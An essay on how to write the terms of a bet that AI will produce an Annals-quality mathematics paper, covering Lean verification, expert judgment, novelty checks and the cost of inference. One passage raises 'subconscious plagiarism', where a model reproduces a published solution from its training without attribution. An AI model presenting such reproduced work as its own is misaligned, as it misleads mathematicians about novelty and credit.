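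The safest choice is a statement that Mathlib's maintainers have already reviewed. If Mathlib does not yet contain the conjecture, a Lean expert and a specialist in the field should go through the definitions together before the bet begins. The bettors can also ask an AI to try to prove the statement and to disprove it. If it succeeds within an hour on a problem that has been open for decades, the formal statement is probably wrong, though given what AI has done this year, they should also consider that it may have solved the problem. Buzzard thought the strongest evidence that Axiom had stated its classification theorem correctly was that the company's code proved it. People betting on an open problem don't have a proof to check the statement against when they write the terms.

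This approach does not work for a bet on "a good paper", because the bettors don't know which theorem the paper will contain. They could require a Lean proof of its main result, but somebody would have to check the formal statement against the paper after the result was known, when one side would have a reason to dispute the match. OpenAI's 38 incomplete cases show that this check can find real problems.

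The written argument may also be wrong even if the theorem is true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding any Lean proof of a fixed statement and translating a whole mathematical text faithfully. An AI that only has to find a proof can repair or replace a faulty step without anyone noticing, so the Lean proof is little evidence that the original text is correct. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not correspond to the written one. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in every mathematical text, although an expert may still be able to translate a particular paper well.

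Such differences don't matter for a bet on a named theorem, where any valid proof of the right statement is enough, but they do matter for a bet on a paper, because its readers will judge the written argument. If an AI had sent Litt a number theory paper with a complete Lean proof, he could have been confident that the theorem was true, but he would still have had to read the paper to decide whether it was good enough for the *Annals*.

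## Judging whether the mathematics is good enough

A proof can be correct and new and still not be worth publishing. Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved some Erdős problems on its own, but Feng and colleagues thought none of the solutions amounted to a research paper. Mathematicians may call a paper good for any of several qualities, some of which are easier to check than others.

| Quality | What anyone can check | What needs judgment |
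|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Whether a search finds an earlier proof | Whether an earlier result already contains this one in substance |
| Difficulty | How long the problem was open and who tried it | Whether it was hard or only neglected |
| Importance | Whether other theorems depend on the answer | Whether those theorems matter |
| New ideas | Whether the methods appear in earlier papers | Whether a new combination of old methods counts |
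| Exposition | Whether the definitions and references are all there | Whether a reader learns why the theorem is true |
| Use to others | How many later papers rely on it | Whether those papers really needed it |

A phrase like "*Annals*-quality" combines all six and leaves the judge to decide how to weigh them. In May 2026, nine mathematicians had to do this in public for a single AI proof.

### The unit distance result

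On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. With many points, a finer grid is better. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* describes a grid with a spacing of 1/5, in which each point well inside the grid is one unit from 12 others, because some diagonals also have length one (3² + 4² = 5²).

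Erdős chose the spacing carefully and got the number of pairs to grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that nobody could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* was large enough. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

The model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs. It did not give a value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that 0.014 works. The improvement is tiny in practice, since *n* to the power 0.014 doubles only when *n* grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. But any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture.

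Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced them with larger number systems called number fields, whose integers can form a grid in many dimensions. In the right fields, many elements have absolute value 1 in every coordinate, so adding one of them to a point moves it one unit in each coordinate. The model took the grid points in a region of fixed radius, projected them onto a plane and let the number of dimensions grow. Sawin explains that the more natural approach is to keep one number field and enlarge the region. This only recovers Erdős's bound, so it gives no reason to expect that changing the field would help.

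OpenAI had been testing the model, which it had not built specially for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team asked it whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. The nine mathematicians OpenAI consulted (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) published their own account, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also give a simplified proof a few pages long, followed by comments from each mathematician.

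### What the nine mathematicians thought

In the most quoted verdict, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals* and the journal had asked him for a quick opinion. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to build a counterexample himself, would have accepted it for any journal. Noga Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement. Litt wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, but that the subject was far from his expertise.

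Gowers also had reservations. He said he did not know enough algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. When he first heard the news, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not claim that this was what had happened.

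Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, and the second would be to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain prime ideals bounded in size. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short. He thought that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, on the number of distinct distances between points, would have needed a much longer one. He admitted he was "speculating wildly".

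Thomas Bloom was less surprised by the result when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less surprised again when he learned that it generalised Erdős's own construction. When he assesses an AI's proof, he asks whether it has taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. His answer here was "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory was more relevant to such questions than people had suspected but introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who studied the AI's proof would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one. She also objected that the AI's paper did not cite closely related earlier ideas, and told Scientific American that this would be professional malpractice in a human who knew the earlier work.

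The comments concern different qualities, so they conflict less than they seem to. A bet that AI would produce an *Annals*-quality paper would have won on Gowers's verdict. A bet that it would have a major new mathematical idea would probably have lost, judging by Gowers's and Bloom's comments, although another of the nine, Arul Shankar, thought the paper showed that models could have "original ingenious ideas".

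The paper answers a question in discrete geometry using algebraic number theory, so it could be classified under either field. Litt had checked the proof, but when he conceded in August he was still waiting for a number theory paper, so he presumably classified this one by its question. A bet that names a field should specify whether papers are classified by their question or their methods.

### Accepted, or only acceptable

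Gowers's verdict was hypothetical, assuming that a human had written the paper and submitted it to the *Annals*, and that he had been asked for a quick opinion. No journal had refereed the paper when he wrote. If bettors had agreed to trust someone like Gowers, a bet that an AI paper "would be accepted" could have paid out that day, but a bet that one "was accepted" would have had to wait for the editors' decision. Full refereeing can also find problems that a quick opinion might miss, such as a gap in the proof or the missing citations that Wood noticed.

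Journal acceptance is an attractive test because it is public and neither bettor controls it. But refereeing is so slow that a bet with a deadline in March 2030 would in practice cover only papers finished by early 2029.

A journal may also reject an excellent paper because of who wrote it. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the listed author of the unit distance paper is OpenAI. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that its journals do not allow AI tools as authors. Naming a person instead may not be enough, because for some AI proofs nobody can honestly meet the usual standard for authorship. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a long-standing norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

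These policies could change before a long bet ends. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, holds that authors are human. But Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that several mathematicians did not sign the declaration because they thought an AI that generates a valid proof should sometimes be credited as its author. The bettors should therefore agree that a rejection over authorship is not evidence about the paper's quality, and name someone to assess the paper if that happens.

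Referees will usually know that an AI was involved. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require every manuscript to declare its use of AI, and authors should describe any idea or proof that an AI contributed and say where it appears. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, urges all journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosures. Disclosure is probably good for mathematics, but it lets a referee's opinion of AI affect the verdict in either direction.

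### Experts, blinded panels and scales

A named expert can decide within days and can ignore the rules on authorship. But the bettors then depend on one person's taste and knowledge of the right field. The expert's opinion may also depend on when the bettors ask for it, even if the expert, unlike Litt, has no stake in the bet. Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and "declare it obvious after the fact", and Bloom became less enthusiastic as he learned more.

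The expert may also be using a different standard. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that anyone assessing a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools could reproduce. This may be sensible for a mathematician's work, but it would make a bet on an AI paper almost impossible to win, and it would lower the value of the same paper every time the tools improved. Bettors can avoid both problems by asking the expert a fixed question: if a human had submitted this paper to the *Annals* in 2025, would you have recommended acceptance?

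A blinded panel would compare the AI's paper with human papers without knowing which was which. This would prevent bias for or against AI if the blinding worked, but often it won't. After May 2026, any specialist shown a disproof of the unit distance conjecture would have known that it came from an AI. Specialists would also recognise many of the published papers used for comparison. Blinding works best on results that have not attracted attention, and these are less likely to be of *Annals* quality.

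The panel also needs a pass mark. Suppose the judges rank the AI's paper alongside ten papers from the *Annals* of 2025. If it must finish in the top half, many papers that the journal published would fail. If it only has to avoid coming last, a typical *Annals* paper would fail about one time in 11, but a somewhat weaker paper might pass because the judges made a mistake. The bettors have to choose whether "as good as the papers in the *Annals*" means as good as the average paper or as good as the weakest one.

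Alongside their autonomy scale, Feng and colleagues proposed one for significance.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or a student exercise |
| 1 | A new result that falls short of a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, of the kind the top five general journals publish |
| 4 | A landmark of the kind that appears once in a generation |

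Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians write, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones, because Feng and colleagues thought that finer divisions would cause disputes. A bet on Level 2 would therefore be easy to settle but wouldn't show much about quality. Level 3 is more useful for a bet on the *Annals*, which is one of the five journals. Feng and colleagues say that almost all mathematicians agree on which five are the best but would argue about how to rank them, so a bet on "a top-five journal" may cause fewer disputes than one on the *Annals* alone.

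However, Level 3 is defined by publication, so a judge who uses it before a journal has decided must still guess what the journal will do. The raters may also be the AI's own developers. Feng and colleagues rated five papers with contributions from Aletheia at Level 2 when the papers had been submitted but not yet published. They were modest about Level 3, writing in February 2026 that no autonomous result they knew of had come close. Three months later, Gowers and Tsimerman thought one had reached it.

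For a bet of a few hundred dollars, the best choice is probably a named, disinterested expert who answers a fixed question. Journal acceptance can be an alternative way to win, but it should not be the only way. If the stakes are large enough to pay for more judges, a panel reduces the influence of one person's taste, though by less than people might expect.

### How much a panel helps

Suppose that each of three judges gives the right verdict on a paper with probability *p*, and that they make mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are, which has probability

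*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.77, this is 0.457 + 0.409, or about 87%. A panel of five would be right about 92% of the time.

Judges in the same field do not make mistakes independently, because they had similar training, read the same journals and admire the same kinds of proof. Suppose each of three judges is right 77% of the time. If their shared taste leads them to the same verdict on half of all papers and they judge the other half independently, the majority verdict is right about 82% of the time. Adding judges helps little, since even an enormous panel could not exceed 88.5%, the average of 77% on the first half and 100% on the second.

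The nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof were not independent in this sense either. OpenAI chose whom to consult, they wrote a paper together, and Gowers relied on Sawin for part of his assessment. Their favourable comments are therefore weaker evidence than nine from people who had never spoken to each other. Bettors can reduce the problem by choosing judges from different specialities and countries and collecting their verdicts before they confer.

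The 77% is an assumption, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often mathematics referees agree about quality. Bettors with enough money at stake could test their judges beforehand. They could collect 20 papers, half from the *Annals* and half from a good but less selective journal, remove the names, and ask each judge to say which journal each paper came from. A judge who is right 77% of the time would get about 15 right, and someone guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. The judges should not have seen the papers before, which is hard to arrange with papers in their own field, and papers from other fields would test a different skill.

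### Whether somebody has already proved it

Some of the most embarrassing mistakes have been about novelty, even though it looks like the easiest quality to check. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published answers that he had missed, which was useful as a literature search. Weil deleted the post.

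Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems that December show how common this is. Feng and colleagues took the 13 solutions that answered Erdős's questions and sorted them by what was already in the literature.

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found the first known solution | 2 |
| Found the first known solution to one part of a problem | 2 |
| Found its own solution, but an earlier one turned up later | 4 |
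| Found a solution that was already in the literature | 5 |

Nine of the 13 problems already had answers. One answer was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to know that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another problem was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 test for selecting China's Olympiad team. The solutions to the other four are only provisionally new, since earlier ones may still turn up.

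The four solutions that Aletheia found itself are harder to classify. The team searched its reasoning logs and saw no sign that it had copied the published answers. But a model may have absorbed an answer during training and reproduce it without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". A bettor who cares only about ability might want to count an independent rediscovery, but independence is so hard to prove that it is simpler to exclude every solution that was already published.

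The more famous a problem is, the less searching is needed for earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues concluded that many Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Alon thought every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered the unit distance problem, so an earlier solution was unlikely to have been overlooked. An unfamiliar theorem in an AI's paper needs a much more thorough search.

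A bet could require two searches before anyone pays. A specialist would look for the theorem in the field's own literature, and an AI system with internet access would look for it in other fields, under other names and in contest archives. The bettors would then post the result publicly and allow, say, 60 days for anyone to point out an earlier source. Only sources that were public before the AI being tested began its work should count. After the 60 days the payment should be final, because otherwise the loser could keep searching for years.

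The clause also has to define what counts as an earlier proof. A reasonable rule is that the older source must state the theorem, or imply it by a step that a specialist would call routine. Under this rule, the 1981 remark would disqualify an AI's solution to that problem. The earlier papers that Wood wanted the AI to cite would not disqualify the unit distance result, because they contained some of its ideas but not the theorem.

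### Theorems and understanding

All these tests assume that a very good theorem makes a very good paper. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, disputes this in his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. He builds on a remark by the Fields medallist Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, Fermat's Last Theorem matters mainly because attempts to prove it led mathematicians to develop new ways of thinking.

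Bessis argues that mathematicians rewarded theorems because theorems were a good proxy for new concepts. People find proofs so hard that anyone who settled a major conjecture had almost certainly invented a useful idea. He illustrates this with his own career. His reputation rests on a proof of a well-known conjecture, but he thinks his better work was two definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. One of those definitions made the proof possible.

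AI weakens the connection between theorems and concepts because it can solve problems by combining ideas that already exist. Bessis uses "the Overhang" for the results that could be proved this way but have not yet been, and he expects it to be gigantic. The unit distance proof, which came out a month after his essay, fits his description fairly well because the model applied number theory that was already in the literature to a problem in geometry.

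This objection does not depend on AI being weak. Bessis expected leading companies to score ten out of ten on First Proof's kind of problem within a year. He also recalls thinking, on the eve of a talk on November 18, that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come as early as 2027 or 2028 (*Beyond the theorem economy*, 2026). Alpöge announced such a proof two days after the talk.

A sceptic could use the argument to escape a lost bet, and Bessis concedes that it sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse". The *Annals* has long published solutions to famous problems whether or not they introduced new concepts. If two people bet on an *Annals*-quality paper, the loser cannot reasonably add a requirement for conceptual depth after the paper appears. Bessis's argument works better as a limit on what people conclude from the result. Such a paper would show that AI can produce work that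 meets the journal's standard, but would leave open whether it can develop the concepts that mathematicians use to understand a subject.

People who want to bet on understanding need to write it into the terms of the bet. They could ask an expert Bloom's question of whether the paper taught mathematicians something new. They could also require that, within two years, three papers by people with no connection to the developer use a definition or method that the AI introduced. Citing the theorem would not be enough, since a famous result attracts citations whether or not anyone learns from it.

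Such a clause must also say who may do the explaining. In the unit distance case, Alon and colleagues shortened the argument, connected it to earlier work and worked out why people had missed it. Later mathematicians may well learn the method from their version rather than the AI's. That should count in the AI's favour if the bet is about whether AI can find ideas that people go on to use. But if the bet is about whether AI can make mathematics clear to people, the judge should consider only what the AI wrote.

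## Measuring what the result cost

An AI's paper can be correct, new and good enough for the *Annals* but still fail to meet the bet's terms because it cost too much to produce. Besiroglu's market caps inference costs at $100,000, but its wording does not specify whose prices to use or whether the cap includes failed attempts.

### Pricing the computing

The bettors can choose from at least five measures.

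| Measure | How to calculate it | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at list price | Multiply the tokens of each type by the developer's published prices | Anyone with the usage logs | The developer sets the prices |
| Chip-hours at rental price | Multiply the hours on each type of chip by what a cloud company charges to rent one | The cloud company, or an auditor if the developer owns the chips | A chip may serve many users at once |
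| Arithmetic operations | Count the additions and multiplications | The developer, or anyone if the model is public | An operation has no fixed price |
| Energy | Meter the electricity | Whoever runs the data centre | Leaves out the price of the chips |
| Developer's internal cost | Add up chips, power, buildings and staff, and assign a share to this job | An auditor with access to the accounts | Depends on accounting choices and is usually secret |

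For most bets, the best measure of cost is the number of tokens used multiplied by their list price. Either bettor can calculate it, and it shows what a mathematician would have paid for the same work. The developer's own cost may differ because, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. Chip-hours are therefore a better measure for bets on whether AI uses fewer resources than people do.

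Chip-hours can also measure the cost of systems that nobody sells. Google DeepMind's specialised prover AlphaProof has no list price, but the company put AlphaProof's share of the work on Erdős problems at about 27.5 chip-hours, or $60, per problem. Without such a conversion, reported costs tend to omit the prover's share. *h1* (2026), which compares another proving system with Google DeepMind's, notes that the published cost figures leave AlphaProof out.

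Some agents determine how long they run. Feng and colleagues could not precisely control how much computing Aletheia used. A bettor who wants a firm cap on cost needs software that stops the run when spending reaches the cap.

A new model may not have a price yet when it produces its result. This was the case when Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures, with a limit of $300 each. Its software calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so runs that stopped at a recorded $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Epoch AI recalculated the cost of every run and disallowed one solution because it had cost $405. The recalculation did not fully fix the test, because the model had paced its work using a display that still showed about $140 left when the real budget had run out.

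The same correction probably applies to OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, whose cost the company also calculated at Sol's prices. If the internal model that found them cost as much per token as Astra did later, OpenAI's figure of "under $2,000" becomes under about $4,000.

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on visual puzzles, had to estimate the cost of running OpenAI's o3 before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, the foundation used the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, as a stand-in and estimated that o3 might cost $30,000 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives $20,000 for what is presumably the same version. Reasonable estimates can differ by half, so a bet needs a rule for setting the price. The bettors could use the model's list price if the developer releases it within six months, and otherwise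 the price of the developer's most expensive public model on the day of the run.

### The average cost of a success

Suppose each run of an AI system costs *c*, checking its output costs *v*, and a run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Write *E* for the average spending needed to get one success. Everyone pays for the first run and its check. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the search starts again from the beginning, so

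*E* = (*c* + *v*) + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = (*c* + *v*)/*p*.

If each run costs $2,000, checking its output costs $500, and 1% of runs succeed, the expected cost per success is $2,500 ÷ 0.01, or $250,000. The developer could still truthfully say that the winning run cost $2,000.

A trader on Besiroglu's market pointed out that "$100,000 per paper" can be read in two ways, and the example gives a different result under each. If many copies of the AI get $100,000 each and more than one has to produce a paper, each budget pays for 40 runs and their checks, and the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. About 330 of a thousand such copies would produce a paper, so Besiroglu would win easily. If the average spending per paper must be at most $100,000, the same system fails, because it would need a success rate of at least 2.5%. The market's budget covers only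 inference, so a strict reader would leave out the $500 checks, but the average would still be $200,000.

The average is the better reading because Litt and Besiroglu wanted to compare AI with a mathematician, and a university pays a mathematician's salary in unproductive years as well as productive ones.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without the checking cost. It defines a model's cost-of-pass as the average cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds, so the figure is infinite for a model that never succeeds. It also defines a "frontier" version, which is the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert. Besiroglu's bet concerns the best AI models of March 2030, so the relevant figure is the lowest among models alone. If one model can write a paper for $80,000, it doesn't matter that the others need $1 million.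 Erol and colleagues tested models on questions with known answers, where checking costs almost nothing, but checking research can cost more than the run that produced it.

In Epoch AI's tests on Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra's two solutions came from runs that cost $218 and $247. The other 66 runs continued until the budget ran out. Failures typically cost more than successes because a system stops when it succeeds. The whole exercise cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

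Two solutions are too few to measure a success rate well. A 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 68 runs from about 0.4% to 10%, which puts the cost per solution between $3,000 and $84,000. If the bettors write "expected cost" into their terms, they could both accept the data and still disagree about who won. A safer measure is the money actually spent on a set of runs named in advance, divided by the number of successes.

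Epoch AI then made further attempts, with various budgets and settings. Astra solved one of the conjectures in all six of its attempts, at an average cost of about $159, and another in one of three attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures and solved none. These results fit badly with the assumption that each run has the same small chance of success. The model could solve a few of the problems fairly reliably but apparently could not solve most of them at all, and more runs on those only add to the cost. Across all the attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on five solutions, or more than $44,000 each.

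### What belongs on the bill

One could therefore calculate the cost of an AI solution to an important Erdős problem as $159, $10,000 or $44,000, all with correct arithmetic, depending on which failures one includes.

Published costs often leave out failed attempts. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems at a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If each of the 353 problems had cost $300 to attempt, the average cost per solution would have been nearly $12,000. *h1* gives a problem's cost only for successful attempts, following what it describes as Chaudhuri and colleagues' practice. All 16 of its runs on one problem timed out, so it calls that problem's cost undefined, whereas Erol and colleagues would call it infinite.

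*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, with a limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of them at an average cost of $10 each, and none cost more than $47. That average appears to cover only the successful attempts. If each of the 345 failures used its full $50, the cost per success was about $127. *Eureka* (2026) counts every failed attempt and reports token charges of 17 cents per problem on a set of university contest problems. That figure is not comparable with the $10 because the accounting and the difficulty of the problems both differ.

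Whether to count attempts on other problems depends on the claim. In a bet on a named theorem, only attempts at that theorem should count. In a bet on a good paper on any topic, the developer has to find a problem the system can solve, so the cost should include that search. When a reader asked how many conjectures OpenAI had tried before announcing its ten August results, Understanding AI's writer guessed that at most 1% to 5% of attempts had succeeded. At $2,000 per attempt, a 5% success rate means $40,000 per result, and 1% means $200,000. At Astra's later prices, the range would be roughly $80,000 to $400,000. If Litt's cap applies to the average cost, the August results may not have met it as comfortably as the $2,000 figure suggests. However, little evidence supports the guess, and OpenAI's October release, which had results on about 9% of the problems posed, suggests a lower cost.

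A limit on average cost also rewards giving up early. Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures solved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. A system that solves 30% with a limit of $50 per conjecture should therefore solve about 20% with a limit of $5, at no more than $25 per success. A developer who wanted a low average cost would choose the smaller budget and leave the harder conjectures unsolved. The bettors can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of successes on a fixed list of problems, as well as a maximum average cost.

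#### Checking, formal proofs and training

People do not have to check every run, since many systems discard their own bad answers. If they check a fraction *q* of the runs, the expected cost becomes (*c* + *qv*)/*p*. Mathematicians graded about 15 candidates for each of Aletheia's correct solutions to Erdős problems. At an assumed $500 per candidate, that is roughly $7,700 of mathematicians' time per correct solution, not counting the time needed to check whether the solution was new.

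Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results that cost about the same to find but very different amounts to check. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which effectively halved the strength of its keys. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at customer prices. The work included a program that carries out the attack, so anyone can see that it works.

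The other result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This result also cost roughly $100,000. Nobody can run the attack, because the attacker would first have to get about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the method and writing the paper. At $100 an hour, 300 hours of their time would add $30,000.

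The HAWK figure of "approximately $100,000" would be hard to use in a bet with Litt's limit, because it could mean $95,000, which is under the limit, or $110,000, which is over it. The figure also leaves out the salary of the researcher who worked with Claude for a week, and presumably the cost of trying other ciphers, on some of which Claude achieved much less. Bettors who expect the cost to be close to the limit should ask for an exact total from the usage logs.

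Writing a proof in Lean can cost more than finding it, especially if the proof uses standard results that Lean's library does not yet contain. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten of OpenAI's August results came with Lean certificates. If a bet counts only the cost of "the paper", a company could leave out the cost of formalization. The simplest rule is to count that cost if the bet requires a Lean proof, and to exclude it if the developer adds one voluntarily.

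A bet also needs a rule for training costs, because a developer can spend more on training to spend less on inference. Feng and colleagues report that the January 2026 version of Gemini Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the computing that the July 2025 version needed to perform equally well on Olympiad-style proofs. The developer paid for this saving by building a better model. Leaving out that expense seems fair when the model is for general use, since the cost is spread over millions of customers. It would be unfair if a company spent $10 million training a model on one conjecture and reported only $1,000 of inference. A bet could exclude general training but count any training that is aimed at the problem and begins after the developer has chosen it.

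### What a cost limit does to a score

ARC Prize has more experience with cost limits than any mathematics benchmark. The preview version of o3 scored 76% on its first set of puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. With a limit anywhere between those two prices, the same model would have scored 12 points lower. Solving 12 more puzzles in every hundred cost an extra $19,800 per puzzle attempted, which works out at $165,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

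ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* limited spending on each entry to $10,000, enough for 50 puzzles at $200 each or half of one at $20,000. The foundation offered up to $2,500 towards the cost of reproducing a record score and left entrants to pay the rest, to encourage them to make their programs more efficient. For its 2025 competition, which used harder puzzles, ARC Prize (2025) required a score of 85% at about $2.50 per puzzle to unlock the grand prize. It also kept a separate leaderboard without that limit on computing. A bet that "an AI will score 85%" therefore has to specify which list counts, because the best score on one may be far above the best on the other.

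On the later puzzles, eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* reported that a human panel averaged 60% at $17 per puzzle, while o1-pro scored 1% at $200. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $28 per solved puzzle for the people and $20,000 for the model. The model therefore cost about 12 times as much per attempt and about 700 times as much per solved puzzle.

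### What a human paper costs

It is not easy to say whether Litt was right to put the cost of a top mathematician's *Annals* paper at roughly $100,000.

Erol and colleagues estimate the cost of a human answer from the expertise a question needs, how long an expert would take and what the expert would charge. They assume that a qualified expert almost always gets the answer. This is reasonable for exam questions, but a mathematician who sets out to write an *Annals* paper usually doesn't end up with one. The human cost should therefore include failed attempts, as the AI's cost does. If each year a mathematician's research costs *s* dollars and produces *r* papers of that standard, the average cost of such a paper is *s*/*r* dollars.

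Suppose a university spends $150,000 to $300,000 a year on a mathematician's salary and benefits, and the mathematician does research half the time. The research then costs $75,000 to $150,000 a year, though pay varies a great deal between countries and universities.

| *Annals*-quality papers | Research at $75,000 a year | Research at $150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | $75,000 | $150,000 |
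| One every three years | $225,000 | $450,000 |
| One every ten years | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |

By this estimate, $100,000 is about right for the few people who write such a paper every year, and low for everyone else who publishes in the journal. But the estimate counts all of a mathematician's research time toward the best papers, when most of it goes into other papers that also have some value. Suppose ten years of research produced one *Annals* paper and 20 good papers elsewhere. If the other 20 account for three-quarters of the work, the *Annals* paper cost between about $190,000 and $375,000, rather than $1 million. However, many papers have several authors, and counting all their time raises the cost.

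So $100,000 seems a fair estimate of what a result by one of the most productive mathematicians costs, and it is probably right to within a factor of ten. It seems a fairly demanding limit for an AI being compared with a typical *Annals* author, but a demanding limit makes sense for a claim about whether AI can beat top mathematicians.

The human and AI figures should include the same kinds of costs. Referees generally check human papers for free, so the human figures above leave out their time. If a bet counts the cost of experts' reading for the AI, it should count it for humans as well. The cost of training, and of the literature both draw on, should also be treated the same way for both. Nobody charges a mathematician's ten years of study to a single paper, so a bet shouldn't charge all of an AI's training to a single result.

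### Falling prices

A spending cap that looks strict when the bet begins may be loose by the deadline. Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 million today will cost $100,000 in about 1.8 years (log 100 ÷ log 13).

The rate varied with the type of task and with how long ago an AI had first reached that level of performance. The table shows how long the same fall would take if each rate stayed constant.

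| Fall in price per year | Where Roodman and Bye found it | Time from $10 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Just after AI first reaches a level | 13 months |
| 16- to 19-fold | Mathematics benchmarks | 19 to 20 months |
| 13-fold | Overall | 21 to 22 months |
| 7- to 10-fold | Games | 24 to 28 months |
| 4.7-fold | Two years after AI first reaches a level | 36 months |

Other measurements vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of annual declines from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of contest problems but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME contest. At that slower rate, the fall from $10 million would take almost four years.

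It is unclear which of these rates, if any, applies to research. A new research ability is one that AI has only just reached, which suggests that its cost will fall quickly at first. But these benchmarks all consist of tasks that developers can measure and improve on directly, with answers that a computer can mark. No such test exists for writing a good number theory paper. Feng and colleagues found that giving Deep Think more computing raised its scores on Olympiad problems and PhD-level exercises, but it still made too many mistakes in the longer arguments that research requires. They concluded that more computing would not be enough on its own, and built Aletheia.

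Another reason for caution is that computing is only part of the cost. In the earlier example, each run cost $2,000 and each check $500, with a 1% success rate. Suppose *c* falls 13-fold a year while experts keep charging the same.

| | Cost of a run | Cost of a check | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $2,000 | $500 | $250,000 |
| After one year | $154 | $500 | $65,400 |
| After two years | $12 | $500 | $51,200 |

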